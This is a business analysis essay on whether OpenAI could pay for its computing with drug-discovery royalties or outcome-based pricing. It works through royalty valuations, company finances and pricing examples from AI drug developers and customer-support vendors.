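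According to LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026), discovery usually takes four years, and most drug development spending comes long afterwards, in late-stage trials. A supplier that takes a royalty leaves its partner to pay for those trials.

Recursion does both, and its accounts show how expensive it is to own drugs. It began 2026 with five drugs of its own in clinical programmes. One is for familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited disease that causes growths in the gut and has no approved medicine. Recursion estimates the potential market at more than $10 billion. In the second quarter it took in $7.7 million in revenue, mainly from partners, spent $89.6 million on research and development, and lost $131 million. Its cash fell by $197 million in the first half of the year, an amount roughly replaced by the $200 million it raised in October.

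Isomorphic is also developing its own drugs, as TipRanks noted in October 2025. In March 2025 it raised $600 million from outside investors, about seven times the combined upfront payments from its two original partnerships. In January 2025, Hassabis hoped to have a drug in trials by the end of the year. A year later he moved the target to the end of 2026, so reaching trials has been slow even for a company with Alphabet's backing and some of the best models in the field.

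Some OpenAI researchers also seem to prefer ownership. *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* (Dina, 2026) reports that Wang was leaving in July 2026 to found a drug company that might look for new uses for approved or failed drugs. Wang disputed the reported description of the company and the funding figures. Finding a new use for an approved drug can skip years of early testing, which would reduce the cost of ownership.

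### What Anthropic is doing

Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio looks more like a purchase of talent than a move into owning drugs. Coefficient had nine employees and was only a year old, according to pharmaphorum's *AI giant Anthropic buys Coefficient Bio for $400m*, so the reported price of $400 million comes to about $44 million per employee. A person with knowledge of the deal told Muppidi and Palazzolo, in *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million*, that the team was joining the group that develops Anthropic's tools for the biotech industry. Anthropic had not confirmed the purchase when pharmaphorum reported it, so this account of its plans is unofficial.

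Anthropic has confirmed that it is working on drugs of its own. Its *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (October 2026) announced programmes for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy and partnerships with six organisations. The muscular dystrophy work came from another company it bought, Mithril Medicine, whose only employee was its founder, Cody Tranbarger. According to 龙, in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药*, Tranbarger had used Claude to help manage contracts and experiments with 11 outside laboratories, and took one treatment from an idea to promising early results in mice in under 18 months. Human trials could start at the end of 2028 at the earliest.

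Anthropic has changed direction. According to TipRanks, it presented itself in October 2025 as a company that helps scientists, unlike Isomorphic, which develops its own drugs. By September 2026, it had a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area, as its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, confirmed in Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026).

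Anthropic's stated reasons for its drug work have little to do with drug sales. According to The Decoder, it chose diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable, plans to focus on the stages before human trials, and expects the experience to help it build better models and tools. The choice of diseases also keeps it from competing with most of its customers. Chai similarly says it wants to arm the drug industry rather than compete with it. But Anthropic has had shareholders to satisfy since its stock market listing, and CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* describes its drug work as part of its plan for growth and profit.

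Anthropic's partnerships also show how much a single general-purpose model's contribution can vary. Divergence Labs used Claude to produce about 35,000 antibody designs for food allergies in roughly a month, largely without human help. Early screening found 20 that could pull the allergy-causing antibody IgE off immune cells, and three of these worked better than the standard drug. Enveda used Claude to check 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents, which cut staff review time from more than 25 hours to less than three. A drug maker might agree to a royalty for designs like Divergence's, since Isomorphic gets one for similar work, but it would have no reason to pay one for checking documents.

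### Where OpenAI's proposals fit

Existing contracts offer the most support for the outcome-based pricing Friar wrote about. Milestone payments are routine, and Recursion has collected some. But payments at the discovery stage are modest, and collecting a few million dollars at a time would be a small business for OpenAI.

The share of sales that Friar described on the podcast would be an ordinary royalty. But OpenAI would be supplying something closer to Chai's software, and Chai's terms are secret. OpenAI would have a better case for a royalty if it ran the whole search and handed over a list of tested compounds, as Isomorphic and Recursion do, but then it would need chemists, biologists and laboratory partners as well as a model.

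In the version she described at Davos, the drug maker would license the drug to OpenAI. This is the reverse of Insilico's deal, in which the AI company developed drugs at its own expense and licensed them to the drug maker. Lilly's $115 million payment shows how much even untested drugs can be worth, so a drug maker would want a lot of compute in exchange for broad rights. A small company with no other way to pay might consider such a deal.

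Altman's version of the proposal is a form of royalty financing. OpenAI would enter at the same stage as the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation did, more than a decade before any sales. It would be less patient than a charity and would lack the late-stage evidence that Royalty Pharma had for rimegepant.

The closest precedent for OpenAI as a company is probably Schrödinger, which helped design zasocitinib. Schrödinger earns most of its revenue by licensing software to drug makers, and customers who only use the software keep what they discover. In a smaller number of partnerships, its own scientists help design the drug, and it takes shares, milestone payments or royalties. Schrödinger co-founded Nimbus and received about $147 million for its stake when Takeda bought zasocitinib in 2023. Altman and Weil described a similar division between ordinary customers and a few special partners.

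Schrödinger's software is built for designing molecules, and the company's largest payout came from Nimbus shares it had held since Nimbus was founded. No supplier of a general-purpose model appears to have disclosed a royalty on a drug.

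## Whether royalties could help pay for OpenAI's computing

On OpenAI's podcast, Friar included drug licensing among the business models that would let her keep paying for compute. But OpenAI needs huge sums before 2030, and a drug it starts looking for now is unlikely to be on sale by then. In the meantime, Altman's version of the deal would make the shortfall worse, because OpenAI would run searches before customers paid for them.

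### Revenue, losses and cash

In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of about $13 billion and spent $34 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). The company spent about $19 billion of that on research and development and close to $6 billion on sales and marketing.

The size of the shortfall depends on the measure. An operating loss is the cost of running the business minus revenue, and it includes costs that use no cash at the time, such as paying staff in shares. A net loss also includes interest, tax, and gains or losses on investments. Cash burn is cash going out minus cash coming in, excluding money from investors and lenders. Rolfes (2026), in *OpenAI*, an analyst note from the data company PitchBook, puts the 2025 operating loss near $21 billion but the cash burn at $8 billion. Most of the difference was costs that used no cash.

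If OpenAI paid for a drug search, all three measures would get worse straight away. The royalty would improve them only once the drug was on sale.

OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third. Its adjusted operating loss still grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The adjusted figure excludes pay in shares, which came to another $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The loss including that pay was about $13.5 billion. But the adjusted loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09.

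In its latest cash forecast, from the start of December, OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, roughly 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). In July, Rolfes gave the company's projections as about $27 billion for 2026 and $63 billion for 2027. If both forecasts define cash burn the same way, the two-year total has fallen slightly, from about $90 billion to $85 billion, but OpenAI needs more of the money sooner, which makes any income that takes ten years to arrive less helpful.

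### The bill for compute

OpenAI has changed its spending plans several times. It once said it had committed more than $1.4 trillion to AI infrastructure over the coming years. According to *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026), the company was telling investors in February 2026 that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030, when it expected revenue of more than $280 billion.

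A July presentation gives a higher figure of about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The July figure covers "computing power and infrastructure" while the February figure covered compute, so some of the increase may be due to different definitions. The presentation also forecast revenue of $350 billion in 2030.

It put negative free cash flow, which is cash burn including spending on equipment and buildings, at $278 billion over the five years, down from about $305 billion in OpenAI's May forecast. Stan explains that spending can rise while burn falls because partners finance much of the construction. The higher revenue forecast presumably helps too. OpenAI still expects to need that $278 billion from investors, lenders or its existing cash by the end of 2030.

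### The dispute over annualised revenue

In September 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion, but in October the figure turned out to be about $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the gap comes from how each figure treats sales through partners.

OpenAI had calculated the $70 billion using Anthropic's accounting method, for investors who wanted to compare the two companies. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for an AI service, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules.

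Landymore (2026) writes in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that people took the correction as an admission that AI companies' businesses were weaker than their leaders had suggested. The correction doesn't show that, since OpenAI keeps the same amount of money under either method. But the $70 billion figure was a poor guide to what OpenAI had available for compute.

The $50 billion figure is an annualized rate, which implies revenue of a little over $4 billion in September. Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $40 billion, and OpenAI expects about $35 billion for the full year, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI expects revenue to triple to about $105 billion in 2027, according to the same article.

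### Whether more compute brings in more revenue

In her January post, Friar argued that OpenAI's revenue "directly tracks available compute". She measured compute by how much power the machines can draw, in gigawatts, and revenue as an annualised rate. The last column shows the ratio of the two.

| Year | Compute | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion | $10 billion |
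| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | About 1.9 gigawatts | Over $20 billion | About $10.5 billion |

The match is close, but it doesn't show that the compute caused the revenue. Friar writes in the same post that "revenue funds the next wave of compute", so revenue accounts for at least some of the growth in compute. A company that expects more customers will also order more machines. If ChatGPT's popularity drove both compute and revenue, they would rise together even if extra machines did nothing to attract customers. There are also only three years of data, and any two quantities that roughly triple every year will match about this well.

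Friar also says OpenAI believes more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster. That is plausible for periods when OpenAI had to limit usage. A good test would be a delay at a data centre that cut the supply of compute without changing demand, but the post doesn't describe one.

OpenAI's results in 2026 suggest that revenue depends heavily on things other than compute. Revenue grew 18% in the second quarter and almost 50% in the third. According to Dina's November article, Bloomberg credited the recovery to newer models, lower prices and more work on AI agents. OpenAI may also have added machines in those months, but compute alone is unlikely to explain such a sudden change.

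At the 2025 ratio of revenue to compute, revenue of $350 billion would correspond to about 33 gigawatts of compute, more than 17 times what OpenAI had in 2025. If demand mostly determines how much compute OpenAI can use profitably, it could build all 33 gigawatts and still miss the revenue target in its plan to 2030.

Drug royalties would be a strange addition whether or not Friar is right that compute quickly turns into revenue. If she is, OpenAI should use its compute to serve customers who pay now. A drug search would look more attractive if she is wrong, because OpenAI may then have more compute than its customers use.

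### What one royalty is worth

The method used to value Insilico's milestone payments also works for a royalty, with one payment for each year of sales:

value today = p × r × S × [1 ÷ (1 + d)^a + … + 1 ÷ (1 + d)^b]

Here p is the chance of approval, r the royalty rate, S the drug's yearly sales, d the discount rate, and a and b the first and last years of sales.

For a cautious estimate, suppose a search has a 5% chance of leading to an approved drug. The OpenAI Foundation's failure rate implies that one candidate in ten gets through trials, so 5% would be right if half of all searches produced a candidate worth testing. Suppose also that OpenAI gets a 3% royalty, which is a little more than Royalty Pharma got on Biohaven's migraine drugs and much less than the top rate in Isomorphic's contract with Lilly.

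In years 11 to 20, the drug sells $700 million a year, about half of what Nurtec sold in 2024. A ten-year wait is fairly short, since for cancer drugs the trials alone take longer than that on average. The discount rate is 12%, a little above the 10% used earlier for Insilico's payments, because OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies and borrowing is expensive for it, as Dina's December article notes. These are all assumptions, and the sales figure is the least certain.

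In a more hopeful case, the chance of approval is 10% and sales start four years sooner. Discovery usually takes about four years, so this is roughly what would happen if every search produced a candidate immediately but trials went no better than they do now.

| Step | Cautious case | Hopeful case |
|---|---|---|
| Years of sales | 11 to 20 | 7 to 16 |
| Yearly royalty (3% of $700 million) | $21 million | $21 million |
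| Ten years of royalties, valued one year before the first payment | $118.7 million | $118.7 million |
| The same payments, valued today | $38.2 million | $60.1 million |
| Chance of approval | 5% | 10% |
| Value of the royalty today | $1.9 million | $6.0 million |

The ten payments total $210 million if the drug succeeds. Discounting them for the wait and the risk of failure reduces their value by about 99% in the cautious case and 97% in the hopeful one.

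So if a search costs $10 million, OpenAI loses money in both cases. To break even, it would need a royalty of about 16% in the cautious case or 5% in the hopeful one. The 5% rate is close to the 6% implied by Royalty Pharma's deal with Biohaven, and drug makers have agreed to higher rates.

At a 10% royalty, however, the hopeful case is worth $20 million, twice the cost of the search. OpenAI could make money from royalties if its AI is very good at discovering drugs and it can negotiate a rate like Isomorphic's.

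### How many drugs it would take

Even a profitable royalty would be tiny next to OpenAI's losses. At $21 million a year per drug, OpenAI would need a full year of royalties from 519 drugs to match its adjusted operating loss for the third quarter of 2026. The FDA approves roughly 50 new drugs a year, so 519 drugs is about ten years of approvals for the entire industry. In the hopeful case, OpenAI would need to fund nearly 5,200 searches to get that many.

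The planned spending of $856 billion over five years is about $19.5 million an hour, so a year of royalties from one drug would pay for a little over an hour of it.

These comparisons are somewhat unfair, because they set income from the 2030s against losses from 2026. OpenAI might be very profitable by then, in which case it wouldn't need the royalties to pay for computing. Royalties on even a hundred successful drugs would bring in $2.1 billion a year, or 0.6% of the revenue OpenAI forecasts for 2030.

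### A much bigger drug, or many more of them

Altman talked about curing diseases, and a cure could have sales far above $700 million a year. Merck's cancer drug Keytruda has sales of about $30 billion a year. A 3% royalty on a drug with sales that high would bring in $900 million a year, and a 10% royalty $3 billion. That would be a noticeable amount for OpenAI, although even $3 billion is less than a third of its adjusted operating loss in one quarter.

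But nobody can plan on finding such a drug. Suppose one approved drug in 100 sells $30 billion a year and the rest sell $700 million. Average sales rise to $993 million, and the value of the royalty in the cautious case rises from $1.9 million to $2.7 million. That increase of about 40% is far too small to change the comparison with OpenAI's losses.

A large portfolio would make the income steadier. In the hopeful case, 1,000 searches at $10 million each would cost OpenAI $10 billion and yield about 100 drugs. At a 3% royalty, the portfolio would be worth $6 billion today, so OpenAI would lose $4 billion. At 10%, it would be worth $20 billion and eventually bring in $7 billion a year.

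That would be a substantial business, but it would require 1,000 good projects whose owners would accept a 10% royalty in exchange for compute alone. The owners of the best projects can often pay cash instead. OpenAI would also have to find the $10 billion first. If all the searches began in 2027, sales would start in 2033 in the hopeful case and in 2037 in the cautious one. Before 2030, the portfolio would only add to the $278 billion that OpenAI already expects to burn.

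### Selling the royalties early

OpenAI could sell a royalty to an investor instead of waiting for the drug's sales. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation sold its royalty rights to Royalty Pharma for $3.3 billion.

Selling the royalty can create some value if the buyer accepts a lower return than OpenAI requires. In the cautious case, ten years of royalties are worth $118.7 million to OpenAI just after approval, a year before the first payment. A buyer satisfied with a return of 8% a year could pay up to $141 million for them. That raises the value of the royalty today from $1.9 million to $2.3 million. OpenAI would still wait ten years for the cash, compared with the 14 years the foundation waited.

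OpenAI could sell a royalty after a good phase 2 result, for less money. It could even try to sell on the day it signs the contract, but the buyer would have no molecule to examine and would have to trust OpenAI's opinion of its own AI. OpenAI would need to sell about 3,300 royalties to raise $20 billion if investors accepted the hopeful case in full, and more than 10,000 in the cautious case.

At that point, selling royalties is just another way to raise money from investors, and it is more awkward than selling shares because OpenAI would first have to find thousands of drug projects.

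### Using spare machines

The calculation looks much better if OpenAI runs drug searches on machines that would otherwise be idle. Friar's figures imply that each megawatt of computing capacity corresponded to about $10.5 million of annualised revenue in 2025. A search that used one megawatt for a year would displace roughly that much in sales if the machines were already fully used. It would probably displace more, because the average includes machines used for training and for free ChatGPT users. A royalty worth $6 million at best would not justify giving up $10.5 million in sales.

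If the machines would otherwise be idle and OpenAI has to pay for them anyway, the main extra cost is electricity. At $80 per megawatt-hour, one megawatt of power costs about $700,000 a year. Even in the cautious case, the royalty is worth $1.9 million, which is more than the electricity costs.

The argument therefore depends on how often OpenAI has spare machines. Friar calls compute "the scarcest resource in AI", which suggests that it rarely does. But she also acknowledges that capacity sometimes exceeds usage. Both can be true, since machines that are full on a weekday afternoon may have room at night. A drug search suits those gaps because it can stop when customers return, while ChatGPT users expect immediate answers.

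Compute may also have become less scarce since she wrote the post. In early December 2026, The Information reported unsold servers and falling rental rates for Nvidia's chips. That report concerns the wider market, and OpenAI could still be short of capacity. If the trend reaches OpenAI, it will have more spare machines, but its offer will be worth less to a biotech, which could then rent its own machines cheaply and run one of the free models.

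According to Friar's post, OpenAI tries to avoid paying for idle machines by committing money in stages as demand appears and keeping its supplier contracts flexible. The better this works, the less spare capacity OpenAI will have for drug searches.

Even on spare machines, royalties wouldn't cover the enormous searches that Altman imagined either, unless a search found many drugs or one with very large sales. At the 2025 average, $1 billion of compute is about 95 megawatts for a year, or 5% of OpenAI's total capacity. One search of that size might fit into idle capacity, but the electricity alone would cost about $67 million, 11 times the value of the royalty in the hopeful case.

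### Where the money can come from before 2030

*A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's business as consumer subscriptions, enterprise products, usage-based APIs and advertising. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that business customers provide the bulk of revenue, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026). That means more than $5 billion in the third quarter. Drug makers that buy tokens or subscriptions already contribute to this total, and OpenAI doesn't have to wait for a drug to be approved to receive that money.

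The best comparison for drug royalties is advertising, another new line of business for OpenAI. ChatGPT began showing ads in February 2026, and they reached $1 billion in annualised revenue in less than 200 days. By early December, Friar put annualised ad revenue at $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after a surge on Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $2 billion figure is safer to use, since holiday advertising may not last. Even that is about as much as 95 successful drugs would bring in at $21 million each.

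| Source | Size | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Over $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Now |
| Consumer subscriptions and advertising | Less than $5 billion in the same quarter | Now |
| Advertising alone | $2 billion a year at the pace before the holidays | Now |
| Lower payments to Microsoft | Up to $97 billion saved | Through 2030 |
| Drug royalties | $21 million a year per successful drug | From 2033 in the hopeful case |

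The Microsoft figure is a saving rather than new income. OpenAI had agreed to pay Microsoft, an early backer, 20% of its revenue. If OpenAI met its long-term revenue goals, that could have cost as much as $135 billion through 2030, according to The Information. A new deal caps the payments at $38 billion, as Rolfes notes. The saving would reach the full $97 billion only if OpenAI met those goals, because it would have owed less on lower revenue. That saving could equal as much as 4,600 years of royalties from a single drug.

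Microsoft's position in that contract resembles the one Altman wants OpenAI to have with drug makers. Microsoft invested early, supplied much of the computing and took a percentage of sales. Once the sales became large, OpenAI negotiated a limit. A drug maker could reasonably ask for a similar limit from the start. That would remove the occasional enormous payment that makes royalties attractive to OpenAI.

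The rest of the money has to come from investors and lenders. OpenAI raised $122 billion earlier in 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed raising $30 billion in September at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but is now seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Investors had shown less interest than OpenAI expected.

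OpenAI also plans to list on the stock market, and filed confidentially to do so on 8 June 2026. Altman had wanted to list as early as September, while Friar had favoured 2027 since October 2025, according to Rolfes. The company now expects to list in the first half of 2027.

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, can better afford to wait for royalties. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and raised more than $100 billion when it listed in November, according to Dina's December article. If drug makers started wanting compute in exchange for a share of sales, Anthropic could afford to offer more than OpenAI could.

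The listing gives OpenAI another reason to prefer early payments. If it signed royalty deals now, its 2027 accounts would show the cost of the searches but none of the income.

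## What OpenAI has sold since February 2026

OpenAI's best-known agreement with a drug maker since Altman's Cisco interview is with Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that sells the weight-loss drug Wegovy. OpenAI has also begun letting some large customers pay only when its AI finishes a job, although the reported example is customer support, not science. No public information shows that OpenAI takes a share of sales under either arrangement.

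### The agreement with Novo Nordisk

Novo Nordisk (2026) announced the partnership on 14 April, ten weeks after the interview. OpenAI's models will help the company analyse complex data and identify promising drug candidates. Much of OpenAI's other work for Novo has little to do with discovery, such as training staff to use AI and helping to make factories, the supply chain and offices more efficient. Novo planned to start with pilot programmes in research, manufacturing and commercial operations, and to finish the integration by the end of 2026.

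The announcement doesn't mention payment, and Bloomberg's *Novo Taps OpenAI to Speed Development of New Obesity Drugs* (2026) reported that Novo did not disclose the financial terms. For its article *OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed Prescription Drug Development*, The Daily Upside asked both companies whether the deal followed the licensing model Friar had described on the podcast, but neither replied.

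The undisclosed price could include a royalty, or it could be a subscription fee or a bulk rate for tokens. An ordinary sale seems more likely, because most of what OpenAI supplies under this contract isn't tied to a particular drug.

Novo employs about 68,800 people. If it bought each of them a subscription at $30 a month, OpenAI would receive about $25 million a year. That is more than the $21 million a year estimated earlier for a royalty on one successful drug, and Novo can afford to pay cash.

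Novo has other AI suppliers. Bloomberg mentions a research deal with the chipmaker Nvidia, and *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development* (Jensen, 2026) reports that Novo adopted Anthropic's Claude Science in September. If Novo's scientists move between several companies' tools, Novo has little reason to promise any one of those companies a percentage of what they discover.

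The lack of published terms is weak evidence against a royalty. OpenAI is preparing to list its shares, so it has a reason to publish figures that look good to investors, as Isomorphic and Insilico did when they published the largest sums they could earn. But some companies evidently prefer to keep their terms private, as Chai and Lilly did.

### The earlier agreements

OpenAI's agreements with Moderna, Sanofi and Formation Bio date from 2024. Moderna gave its staff ChatGPT Enterprise, the workplace version of the chatbot. They used it to build hundreds of custom assistants, including one that helps check the doses chosen for clinical trials.

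In the other agreement, Sanofi (2024) announced that it would work with OpenAI and Formation Bio, a company that develops drugs with heavy use of software, on custom tools for drug development. According to Drug Discovery and Development, Sanofi supplies its own unpublished data, OpenAI supplies AI and expertise, and Formation Bio supplies engineers and its development platform. It isn't obvious who should pay whom, and Sanofi could argue that OpenAI owes it something for the data.

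Altman said in February 2026 that OpenAI had no royalty partnerships, so these older agreements include no royalty unless the companies have since renegotiated them.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public royalty, milestone or equity deal between OpenAI and a drug maker, though a private one could exist. OpenAI's shares in Chai don't count as such a deal because Chai is a supplier to drug makers. The purchase of Orchestra Bio included no announced rights to any drug.

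### Paying only when the AI works

In late August, The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that OpenAI had "in recent months" given some major customers the option to pay only when the AI completes a task. In its example, the task was handling a customer-support request from start to finish. The report relied on one source, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs*. TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works* noted that OpenAI had not announced the change and that the customers, prices and terms were unknown.

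Friar partly confirmed it about a week later, when she told a Goldman Sachs conference that OpenAI was experimenting with prices based on business outcomes, according to Hu. She also named life sciences as one of the industries OpenAI was concentrating on, but Hu doesn't connect the two remarks. OpenAI does not appear to have published any terms since.

Other companies' prices show how such a deal can work. TNW gives these examples from customer support:

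| Product | Price | What the customer pays if the AI fails |
|---|---|---|
| Intercom's Fin | $0.99 per resolved conversation | Nothing |
| Zendesk's AI agents | About $1.20 to $1.50 per verified resolution, for customers who commit to a volume | Nothing |
| Salesforce's Agentforce, at launch | $2 per conversation | The full $2 |
| Agentforce with Flex Credits | About $0.10 per action | The price of every action taken |

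Of the companies discussed here, only Intercom and Zendesk charge by outcome. Salesforce's customers disliked paying $2 for a conversation that achieved nothing, so the company began charging for smaller units of work, though it still charges for actions that fail.

Intercom charged $0.99 per resolution although it expected each one to cost $1.21, according to *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). Intercom's chief executive says the product later became about as profitable as ordinary software.

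Whether a gamble like this makes money depends largely on the success rate. If each attempt costs the supplier $0.60, whether or not it works, and half of attempts succeed, a resolution costs an average of $1.20, close to Intercom's early estimate. The table compares Intercom's price with a usage-based price of $0.75 per attempt, for 1,000 cases.

| | 50% resolved | 80% resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's cost | $600 | $600 |
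| Revenue at $0.99 per resolution | $495 | $792 |
| Profit or loss | $105 loss | $192 profit |
| Margin | −21% | 24% |
| Revenue at $0.75 per attempt | $750 | $750 |
| Profit | $150 | $150 |
| Margin | 20% | 20% |

With usage-based pricing, the supplier makes the same profit however badly the AI does, at least until the customer leaves. With outcome-based pricing, its profit is

N(sP − c)

where N is the number of cases, s the success rate, P the price of a resolution and c the cost of an attempt. The supplier breaks even at a success rate of about 61%, and earns more than it would from usage-based pricing above about 76%. A supplier that expects its model to improve might therefore accept a loss at first, as Intercom did.

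The customer still bears most of the cost of failure. If staff have to handle the unresolved cases at $5 each, the 500 failures in the first column cost the customer $2,500, compared with the supplier's loss of $105.

A customer could also exploit the deal by choosing which cases to send. Suppose half the cases are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 30% success rate. If the customer sends all 1,000 at the outcome-based price, the supplier collects $594 and almost breaks even. But if the customer pays by usage for the easy cases and sends only the hard ones at the outcome-based price, the supplier collects about $149 on the hard cases and spends $300. Royalty deals face the same risk of adverse selection. It may be one reason OpenAI limits the offer to selected large accounts, where it can negotiate which cases the deal covers.

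Failed attempts probably cost OpenAI much less than $0.60. GPT-6 Sol, its mid-priced model, costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Franzen, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, 2026). At those prices, a customer would pay $0.13 for a support conversation that used 50,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens. If each attempt cost a supplier $0.13 and it charged $0.99 per resolution, it would break even by resolving only 13% of conversations. The real cost also includes connecting the model to the customer's systems and checking its answers, and Verdantix's *OpenAI Trials Outcome-Based Pricing* (2026) warns that complicated systems and large data requests can increase the compute bill.

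OpenAI could lose $10 million on one failed drug search. Even at $0.60 per attempt, it would have to fail almost 17 million support cases to lose that much.

Outcome-based pricing is still a minority choice. Rike and Buchanan cite a 2026 survey in which 23% of companies building AI products used it, up from 18% six months earlier. In a Futurum Group survey cited by TNW, 43% of buyers preferred to pay by consumption and 27% by outcome.

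### How Friar's language changed

In her January post, Friar described how OpenAI might share in the value its customers create. Her July posts were mostly about how customers could get more for their money.

OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), by Friar, proposes a measure called "Useful Intelligence per Dollar". It is based on whether the AI completes work that matters, what each successful task costs, whether people can depend on the result, and whether each dollar buys more as usage grows. A company calculates the cost of a successful task by dividing everything it spent on the work, including staff time and repeated attempts, by the number of tasks that were done well enough.

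A model that costs more per attempt can cost less per successful task. Suppose a person spends $10 worth of time reviewing each attempt. Including review, a model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time costs $44 per successful task. A model that costs $5 per attempt and succeeds three-quarters of the time costs $20.

The calculation is sensible, but it also suits OpenAI, whose models are among the most expensive, as Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* notes. Executives told Axios that they were increasingly sending everyday tasks to the cheapest model that could do them and saving the best models for the hardest work. Customers can use the scorecard to judge their bills, and OpenAI can keep charging them for tokens.

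Two weeks later, in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Friar wrote that customers "do not buy tokens for their own sake" but want a result, such as "the scientific question answered". But the new prices she announced in the same post were all per token.

In September, Friar (2026) described a business model made up of advertising, subscriptions and usage-based products in *The Work Now Within Reach*. The post discusses scientific discovery at some length, including an OpenAI model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, but doesn't mention licensing or royalties.

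That omission doesn't show that OpenAI has dropped the idea. The post doesn't mention outcome-based pricing either, even though Friar told investors that same week that OpenAI was trying it. A post about the company's main sources of income could easily leave out an experiment or something that might happen years from now.

She may still have had revenue sharing in mind. An investor's notes on the Goldman Sachs talk, published by 北向牧风 in *高盛TMT大会实录*, describe a path from subscriptions to usage-based pricing to outcome-based pricing, and OpenAI's wish to move from charging by the token towards taking a share of revenue in particular industries. This is weak evidence, because the notes are brief and second-hand, and Hu's report of the talk doesn't mention revenue sharing.

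OpenAI charges the US government for usage rather than taking a share of the value its models create. In September, it ended a trial that gave federal agencies its models for $1 a year and began charging them half its standard usage prices, according to 金融界's *OpenAI结束每年1美元政府试点 转用量定价联邦雇员享五折* (2026). The government's purchasing agency said that 3.5 million federal employees had used ChatGPT during the trial and that the trial had saved $1.4 billion. A 5% share of those savings would have been $70 million, but the two sides would have had to agree on the size of the savings, which is much harder than counting tokens.

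### Which results can OpenAI bill for?

In a January post, Friar listed outcome-based pricing and licensing as ways to charge for scientific work, apparently assuming that a method that suits customer support could also work for drug discovery. Verdantix doubts that OpenAI can easily extend outcome-based pricing even to other kinds of office work, because buyers and sellers often disagree about what counts as success.

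A result is easy to bill for if both sides can define it in advance, see whether it happened, trace it to the AI and find out soon. Clicks on advertisements meet all four tests, and OpenAI was planning to charge for some ChatGPT ads by the click, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans New Pricing for ChatGPT Ads* (2026). Here is how three other results compare:

| Test | Support case | Software task | Approved drug |
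|---|---|---|---|
| Defined in advance | Mostly | Partly | Yes |
| Visible to both sides | Yes | Usually | Yes, with audits of sales |
| Traceable to the AI | Yes, if no person steps in | Partly | Only through a list of covered compounds |
| Known soon | Within days | Within minutes for tests, months for hidden faults | After 10 to 15 years |

For a support case, the main difficulty is deciding what "resolved" means. A customer who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up. Before charging, Zendesk has an AI model check each conversation within 72 hours. This is quick, but the seller's own system determines whether the seller gets paid, so a cautious buyer would want to check a sample of the transcripts. Tracing the result to the AI is easy when it handled the whole conversation.

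Friar's scorecard suggests that an engineering team might count a code change as done when it passes its tests. But code that passes its tests can still be hard to maintain or contain a fault that nobody notices for months. A contract could partly address this by requiring a refund if engineers remove the change within, say, 60 days.

It is harder to settle how much credit the AI should get. The scorecard distinguishes among work that is ready to use, work that needs correction, and work that a person has to finish. If a customer owed nothing for code that needed correction, an engineer could change one line to avoid the fee, much as a biotech could change one atom of a molecule to avoid a narrow royalty. But charging the full fee would make the customer pay OpenAI for repairs the customer's own engineers made.

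AI's contribution is even harder to trace when the result is money. Salesforce negotiates some contracts whose price depends on how much its AI increases a customer's revenue or cuts the customer's costs, according to PYMNTS. The payments company Stripe warns that a rise in sales "could stem from product tweaks, marketing campaigns or seasonality". A study OpenAI published in August found no meaningful link between how much a company's employees used ChatGPT and its revenue per employee, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*. But the revenue figures dated from before the employees started using ChatGPT, so the study can't show whether AI raises revenue.

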